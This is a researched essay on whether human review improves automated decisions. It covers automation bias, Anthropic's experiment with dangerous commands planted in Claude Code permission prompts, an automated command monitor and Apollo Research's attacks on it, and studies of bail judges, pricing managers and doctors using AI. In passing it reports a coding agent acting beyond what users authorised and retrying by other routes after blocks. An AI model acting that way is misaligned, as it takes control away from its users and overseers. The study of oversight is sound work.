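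Seeing the machine's answer can also change how a person reads the case. A judge who has seen a defendant's high risk score tends to notice whatever fits it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats a similar tendency as an obstacle for people judging the output of an AI system they know is usually right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an AI recommendation changed how much evidence people considered sufficient, and therefore which errors they made. Systems that helped people weigh hypotheses without recommending an answer left that threshold close to its level without AI.

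Checking a decision independently takes time that reviewers often lack. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every grade, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline grades. Spatola adds that productivity targets put officials at a disadvantage if they question a system's output, so accepting it becomes reasonable.

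### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change the outcome. A caseworker whose objections nobody acts on has only the appearance of it.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the case and the software to recognise a bad decision, and knows what to do about it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
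- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct unfair rankings may have conflicting aims.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and meeting the fourth makes her effective as well. All four can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given job. The conditions are most useful for finding out why a review fails, because the remedy depends on which condition is missing. For example, more time will not help a caseworker who has no access to the payslips.

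A measure can also strengthen one condition and weaken another. The caseworker may pay closer attention if she has to justify her decisions, but if she has to file a report after every override, she may let a refusal stand even though she thinks it is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

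### A test with 1,053 people

Coding agents provide unusually good data on missed errors because they ask for approval so often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

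Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the largest test. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and its permission prompts ask the user to approve individual actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The research vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran even if approved.

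Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. An automated check, in which an AI model decides whether to let a command run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. An organisation that adds a human reviewer after an automated check should therefore measure what share of the check's missed errors the reviewer catches. The 13.6% figure would overstate that share here, although people who saw only a few selected commands might examine them more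 carefully.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit would explain the drop. Part of it may also arise because the people who reach 50 prompts include more of those who click quickly.

In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. The 97% approval rate is little evidence by itself of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. It is also poor evidence that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

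The testers in the experiment had the power to refuse, and the text in front of them showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the four conditions for effective review, self-control and fitting intentions are therefore more likely to have failed. The testers were working in a test environment and had no project to lose. Developers might catch more because they know their own code and would suffer if it were destroyed, but real dangerous commands may be harder to recognise than the ones in the test. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in an article that announced the automated check as the new default. The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of what a careful engineer would catch, but it is good evidence that an approval button alone guarantees very little.

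### An automated check in place of a person

Whether the check is a good substitute also depends on how many harmless commands it blocks. Anthropic's August article doesn't give this rate, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, gives it for an earlier version. In that version, a fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower step then reasons about what was flagged. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%.

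The slower step also released some dangerous commands. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the earlier version's miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both steps. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both steps could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the command as approved by the user.

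In the terms of the review inequality, this check has a high detection rate, a low wrongful override rate and almost no cost per review. After a wrongful block, Claude looks for another route and usually needs only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. In a separate pilot, the safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened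 it.

In the earlier article, Anthropic calls the check a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every one carefully. In August the company still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. That advice is reasonable if such changes are few and the person reads them closely, but less so if a change arrives as the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

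### Helping people catch more

Organisations that keep human reviewers can try to make errors seem more common. Airport scanners in many countries insert fake weapons into images of real bags and tell screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a planted T, followed by feedback, raised detection in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

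The benefit was mainly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. When the students searched for both a T and an O, planting more of one letter helped them less with the other. Planted errors in routine pay calculations may therefore do little to help the shift worker. Wolfe's group had earlier tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and pairing searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

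To make its 2% error rate look like 10%, the benefits agency would have to plant about 890 errors among 10,000 claims, which would add roughly $4,400 in review costs. If reviewers then caught 60% of real errors instead of 50%, the agency would save $20,000, but a rise of just 0.16 percentage points in the wrongful override rate would cancel the net gain. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting errors makes more sense as a way to measure detection, or where a missed error costs far more than a wrongful override.

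Another remedy is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the machine's answer. Sterz and colleagues recommend this to protect against anchoring, and cite evidence that making people think for a while before they decide partly counters the effect, though people like the system less. It should improve sensitivity, because the caseworker has to open the payslips to form her own view. But she also has to do the whole job by hand, so the agency loses most of the time the software was meant to save. The agency could review a sample of claims or the most serious refusals this way, but hardly all 10,000.

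Asking reviewers for fewer decisions may do more to keep them attentive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled reviewers who tire, and found that sending more of an agent's actions to a person can make the outcome less safe. If a person can review only a limited number of actions well, reviewing harmless ones leaves less attention for dangerous ones that may come later. The finding comes from a model, not a study of people, but it fits the decline in Anthropic's experiment.

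Each remaining decision can also cover more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which the user approves a plan instead of every step. A plan shows what the agent intends to do, whereas a typical prompt to approve a command shows one line of code. At the benefits agency, a caseworker could approve the rule for averaging irregular earnings instead of signing each letter that applies it. She would then have a chance to correct the shift worker's refusal and all others with the same cause.

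Approving a plan does not control everything that follows. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents can respect their permissions and still exceed the scope of the task, so something else has to check the individual steps, and an automated check suits that job better than a tired person. We also don't know how well people find faults in plans. Users reject 39% of plans, but this may be because the plans contain mistakes or because users would rather do the work another way. Anthropic planted dangerous commands only in permission prompts. Repeating the experiment with faulty plans would show how many of them people catch.

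## When human overrides lower accuracy

A reviewer who reads every case and is willing to object can still make the results worse. With a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a benefit, every override either corrects an error or creates one. If both kinds of error do equal harm, overrides help only when more than half are right. In the first worked example, only about a quarter were right.

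### What a useful override requires

An override is likely to be right if the reviewer has what economists call private information, meaning knowledge that the software lacks, and can tell when it matters. A caseworker who has phoned the shift worker's employer knows that last month's overtime was unusual, a fact missing from the software's data. The more accurate the software, the stronger this information has to be. When the software is wrong 2% of the time, the odds are 49 to 1 that any given decision is right. The caseworker should therefore override it only on evidence that is more than 49 times as likely to appear when the decision is wrong as when it is right. The employer's account may meet that standard, unlike a feeling that the claimant is honest.

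Suppose the caseworker, working alone, decides 90% of claims correctly, against the software's 98%. She picks 2,000 of the 10,000 claims at random and replaces the software's decisions with her own. She makes 200 errors in these claims, where the software would have made 40. Total errors rise from 200 to 360.

Now suppose half of the software's errors fall among 500 claims from people with irregular earnings. If she decides only those claims, still getting 90% right, she makes 50 errors where the software would have made 100, and the total falls to 150. If she instead picks 500 claims at random, the total rises to 240. She is equally skilled in both cases and less accurate than the software overall, so she improves the results only if she knows which kinds of claims the software tends to get wrong.

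### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured the value of overrides in American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city. Under the law, judges there were supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from factors such as age and past convictions, and recommended release or detention. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. But the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, in 37,855 cases between 2016 and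 2020.

These overrides are hard to evaluate because researchers can observe misconduct only among defendants the judge released. If the algorithm recommended releasing a man and the judge jailed him, no one can know whether he would have come to court. This is the selective-labels problem, in which a human decision determines which outcomes enter the data. Studying only released defendants could make the algorithm look better than it is, since judges may have jailed the riskier people among those with low scores. Without a way around this problem, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

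The study's solution relies on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within a given shift. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released many more of them than others. The method works as follows:

1. Take all defendants whose risk score is below some cutoff, and plot each judge's misconduct rate for this group against the share of the group that she released.
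2. Extend the line through these points to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates how many of the group would misbehave if everyone in it went free, which is what would happen if the algorithm released everyone below that cutoff.
3. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that rate.

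The last step separates skill from leniency. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she wants to release more people will have the same misconduct rate as an equally lenient algorithm. Her rate will be higher only if she is worse at picking whom to release.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, which is about 300 extra incidents a year. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although a standard error of 14 points makes that share very uncertain. The judges jailed 17% of defendants, and 15.9% of those they released misbehaved. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. Total incidents would still have been higher because more people would have been free,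 but the judges were evidently not jailing the riskiest defendants.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues compared judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with judges who had a better chance of beating it. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points, while the stronger group lowered it by 1.5. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, political affiliation and legal training made no detectable difference, though former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

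The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The two models performed almost identically. The stronger judges did better than the model that imitated them and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups probably lies in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to aggravating factors noted by court staff. After a hearing for someone accused of a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance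 abuse and financial resources.

These results probably don't reflect judges pursuing goals other than low misconduct. The law did not allow this, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its social cost. A more important limit is that the judges had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Judges who investigated more might make better overrides. However, the algorithm was also a simple points system, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95% when the comparison used a more sophisticated one.

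### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looks for the same pattern across many tasks by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores so that results on different scales can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). An organisation whose staff now decide without AI can therefore expect to gain from giving them AI advice, even if it would gain more by letting the AI decide alone.

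Combining people with an AI produced better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems.

One team of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks, two of which show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
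|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation. Someone who followed the AI on a random 78% of the hotel reviews and used their own judgement on the rest would score 69%, the same as the participants, who were like the caseworker who decides random claims herself. Choosing at random between answers that are 73% and 81% accurate can't produce 90% accuracy, so the people identifying birds must often have known whether they or the AI had the right answer.

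Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict what will happen in a particular workplace. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options, as most reviewers do, and did better when people created something, such as a text or an image. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answers, made no detectable difference on average.

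That last finding may reflect how researchers ran the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice, and never told participants the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition. With feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than whichever was better alone (g = 0.12), and without it, slightly worse (g = −0.17), though the evidence for a difference was tentative. The evidence was stronger for AI systems that explained their answers, where explanations were associated with a gain when participants got feedback (g = 0.30) and a loss when they didn't (g = −0.31). None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may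 explain the result.

The reanalysis suggests that the negative average describes people who have just started using a machine and rarely find out when it is wrong. It may underestimate reviewers who do find out. But many reviewers are in much the same position as those participants. A caseworker who upholds a wrongful refusal hears nothing more unless the claimant appeals, and a bail judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. Feedback can also backfire where errors are rare, as Caruso and colleagues found with visual searches. Reviewers may learn more from feedback on a set of cases that contains many machine errors.

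### Newer AI systems

Most of these experiments tested older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, with similar results. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation.

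AI agents carried out the search, selection and data extraction for this update. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI system from another company found no wrong averages or sample sizes in its own sample of 30. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so few of them can have tested the latest models.

Human involvement can also raise accuracy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o alone answered 71% of questions correctly, which was better than the average person, but people working with it did better still. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they can't simply have been copying its answers. The study attributes the gains to skill in drawing useful material out of the AI, checking for errors and relying on it to the right degree. This is closer to the back-and-forth arrangement that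 Chiodo and colleagues favour than to a caseworker approving or rejecting a finished letter. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people may find it harder to add anything to the much stronger models available now.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer can have useful information that the machine lacks, take the machine's prediction seriously and still combine the two badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The researchers scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists.

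The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. But showing them the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when the AI was unsure or when the radiologist had already been confident that the condition was absent.

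Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, which by itself would only have reduced the benefit of the predictions. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same X-rays. This second mistake can make a radiologist less accurate than she would be without the AI.

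Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a lung condition, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The radiologist and the AI both base their estimates on this shadow, so both arrive at 67%. The AI's agreement adds no information, but if the radiologist counts it as separate evidence, she doubles the odds again to 4 to 1 and becomes 80% sure. The caseworker can make the same mistake with the shift worker. She notices that his declared income doesn't match his employer's records, then takes the software's refusal as confirmation, although the software refused him because of that mismatch.

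The study concludes that if training cannot correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Alex Moehring, one of the study's authors, adds in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly less accurate AI may work better with a person if it uses information the person does not already have, because less information is then counted twice.

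### Algorithm aversion and the price of uptake

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight even though only 16% of them thought it was inaccurate, so open distrust can't fully explain this. When people do distrust a machine, they may be more willing to use it if they can override it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) found that participants in a pricing experiment delegated significantly more often if they could override the algorithm. Delegation rates ranged from 45% to 86%.

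In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment that measured both uptake and accuracy. In 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. They could use an estimate from a statistical model or one from a person, which the researchers had matched to be almost identical. When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time, the opposite of algorithm aversion. When they could adjust it, the share choosing the model rose by 7 percentage points.

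The students' adjustments made the estimates less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them by less. This is a problem because human review is supposed to catch serious errors. The students had only the short profiles to go on, so they may have been unable to recognise large errors. A reviewer with better evidence could catch more of them.

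Overrides can still be worthwhile if they lead people to use the software for work they would otherwise do much less accurately by hand. Take the caseworker who is right 90% of the time by herself, and who lowers the software's accuracy from 98% to 96.4% by deciding a random fifth of the claims. Suppose an agency's staff are all like her, and they use the software for 66% of claims if they cannot override it and 73% if they can, deciding the rest by hand. The right to override then raises the agency's overall error rate from 4.7% to 5.3%. Staff would have to use the software for more than 82.5% of claims for overrides to lower the error rate.

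### Overrides in business

Companies can test overrides more directly than courts can, by blocking some at random and comparing the results. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. An algorithm sets a separate discount for each product in each country. Managers who follow fashion trends can lower the price further, but they choose one discount for all countries. Before the experiments, the researchers ranked the proposed overrides by comparing the profit margins they expected from the manager's price and from the algorithm's.

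The first experiment covered about 33,000 products and blocked only the worst-ranked half of the overrides for 15 days. Profit on the affected products rose by 237%, even though revenue fell by 60%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profits were low to begin with, and some groups of products were losing money. The second experiment covered 650,000 products and blocked overrides whatever their rank. Among products for which managers had proposed an override, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly overall, but blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit. Both experiments lasted about two weeks, which may be too short to show the cost of clothes left unsold at the end of a season.

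Zalando could therefore predict which overrides were worth keeping. Overrides at a car-parts retailer similarly helped with some products and hurt with others. According to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants' overrides made the decisions of the company's data-driven tool less profitable overall, but merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. A newer product has a shorter sales history, so a merchant is more likely to know something that isn't in the data.

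Human discretion has a better record in some kinds of lending. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave half of a large group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. Borrowers' late payments fell further and sales orders grew after lenders departed from the recommended amount, according to a summary of the results in *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021). In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses and whose loan officers see an AI system's recommendation when they decide. The officers added more profit when a decision drew on soft information, meaning knowledge of the borrower that is hard to put into figures, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's or they had reached the limits of what they could take in. Discretion seems to have less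 scope to help with car loans, where an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than the human process, according to *Rise of the Machines*.

How an organisation asks for overrides may also matter. Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment on loan evaluations, says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study at a large European savings bank, found evidence against the worry that staff would override AI investment advice inefficiently. Both results are at odds with the bail study, perhaps because lending staff know more about their customers than a judge can learn from a written report.

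Some machine errors are so large that anyone can correct them without private information. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention algorithms that priced a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Simple upper and lower price limits would also have stopped these errors. The refusal of the shift worker's claim is harder to spot because it looks like any other refusal. Zalando blocked overrides at random to see which ones helped, but an agency could hardly do that when a claimant might lose his home. It could instead have caseworkers record the reason for each override and ask a second caseworker to re-examine a sample. If overrides based on a call to the employer are usually right, and those based on a claimant's manner are usually wrong, the agency can allow the first kind and require more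 evidence for the second.

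## Doctors checking AI diagnoses

Researchers can test human overrides more directly in medicine than in bail or lending, because they can compare the results of doctors, an AI system, and doctors using that system on the same cases. If giving people the final say makes decisions more accurate, doctors using the system should do better than the system alone.

### Two trials with the same six cases

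Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) as well as their usual reference works and search engines, while the others had only the usual resources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave the doctors with ChatGPT a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

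The researchers also gave the cases to the chatbot alone, with a carefully prepared prompt. Its median score was 92%, and they estimated its lead over the doctors without a chatbot at 16 percentage points, though the true lead could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The chatbot alone did better than the doctors, yet doctors who could use it gained almost nothing from it. Goh and colleagues thought that training doctors to write prompts might help, or that hospitals could build prepared prompts into their software.

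Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested something like the second idea on 70 doctors, using the same cases and scoring. They instructed GPT-4 to follow a fixed procedure. In one group, doctors pasted in the whole case, read the AI's analysis and then wrote their own answers. In the other, doctors answered first using ordinary resources, then pasted in the case with their answers, which they could revise after reading the AI's analysis. The system could also produce a table of where the doctor and the AI agreed and differed, with criticism of each diagnosis, and doctors could ask it questions.

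Doctors scored 75% before they saw any AI output, 82% after a second opinion from the AI and 85% when they saw the AI's output first. The AI alone averaged 87%. Everett and colleagues give 90%, but that is a median from 30 responses, so the average is a fairer comparison. Neither group's score with AI help differed significantly from the AI's alone, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

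In the earlier trial, doctors decided what to ask the chatbot. In the new trial, the AI always received the full case, and the doctor saw a complete competing analysis. Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to this change rather than to a better model, since the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. However, their doctors had more experience with chatbots, and those who answered first got a second look at each case, which may account for some of their gain.

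The benefit came mainly from fewer very poor answers. The AI's second opinion improved the doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. Those two items account for only 4 of the 19 points on the scoring scale. Most of the other points are for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, so an AI that writes thorough lists can score well without being much better at naming the disease.

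### Who should answer first

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. This complicates the advice that reviewers should form their own view before seeing the AI's. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 52 clinical studies. Doctors gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first, and junior doctors gained more than senior ones.

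When the doctor answers first, her answers can also bias the AI's. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases and found that the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen her answers, and in 3% when it had not. The AI had been instructed to disregard her answers. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation is counting her own opinion twice, much as the radiologists in the X-ray study did.

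An AI that gives its diagnosis first influences the doctor more, which raises accuracy only if the AI is usually right. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues measured what happens when it is wrong. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

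Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test result that was not in the doctors' case notes.

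Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% for their reasoning and named the right disease in 90.5% of cases, while those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3% and named it in 76.1%. Every doctor took the course, so, as Bihorac points out, the trial can't show how much the course helped. She also describes an earlier study of 457 American clinicians, which found that systematically biased AI predictions made them 11.3 points less accurate than they were unaided. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

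These figures also allow a rough estimate of the value of a doctor's check. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, they got about 62% of the other three right. An AI acting alone would have got those three wrong, provided each planted error named the wrong disease, so the doctors' detection rate was about 62%. But the doctors with sound advice still got 9.5% of cases wrong, so the wrongful override rate was at most 9.5%. If both kinds of error do equal harm and the doctor's time costs nothing, the check breaks even when the AI is wrong in about 13% of cases.

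The true break-even rate is probably higher. The researchers planted errors in half of the recommendations and chose cases that doctors could solve, whereas an AI's natural errors are rarer and tend to occur in cases that doctors also find hard. Both differences would lower the detection rate. But ChatGPT-4o's original advice may have contained a few mistakes, in which case some of the 9.5% were not wrongful overrides.

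### Microsoft's simulated patients

Written cases omit much of a doctor's work, because someone has already gathered the relevant facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, introduced SDBench, a test meant to include that work. It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters in which a doctor or an AI system decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates AI models to make these decisions.

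In the first version of the study, doctors had no access to textbooks or colleagues. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that these conditions strip away the complexity of real practice. The version that *Science* published in October 2026 addressed part of this objection by also testing doctors with reference materials. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard cases, while doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. The lack of reference materials therefore accounted for 14 points of the 61-point gap. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

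Microsoft compared its system with individual doctors, not with the specialist teams who would normally handle many of the hard cases. Published accounts also describe no group of doctors working with the AI, so we can't tell from the study whether giving a doctor the final say would have raised or lowered the AI's scores. The table shows Microsoft's results alongside those of the two trials. The figures from Goh and colleagues are medians.

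| Cases | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six written cases (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| The same six cases (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87% | 82% or 85% |
| Very hard simulated cases (Microsoft) | 36% | 83% | No result |
| Typical emergency cases (Microsoft) | 47% | 80% | No result |

The emergency scores suggest that a doctor would find it hard to improve on this AI. In 100 such cases, the AI gets 80 right and 20 wrong. If a doctor has the same 47% chance of being right in both groups, she would have the right answer in about 9 of the 20 and a wrong answer in about 42 of the 80. If she overruled the AI whenever she disagreed, she would replace more than four correct diagnoses with wrong ones for each error she corrected. She can raise the AI's accuracy only if she can tell the 9 cases from the 42. In practice there would be fewer than 9,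 since doctors and AI tend to fail on the same hard cases.

AI has also done well on records of real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on cases from the hospital's emergency department. In one case, it correctly suggested, based on the patient's records, that his history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained his symptoms. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, advises doctors to treat such systems as an aid until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

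### The argument for leaving doctors out

Results like these led four writers to argue against keeping a doctor in the loop. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in August. It concerns the cognitive parts of medicine, not surgery or other physical procedures. The argument has three steps:

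1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill, as researchers have already observed among endoscopists.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than people and AI together. A doctor who stays in the loop to correct the AI's errors will therefore probably make care worse.

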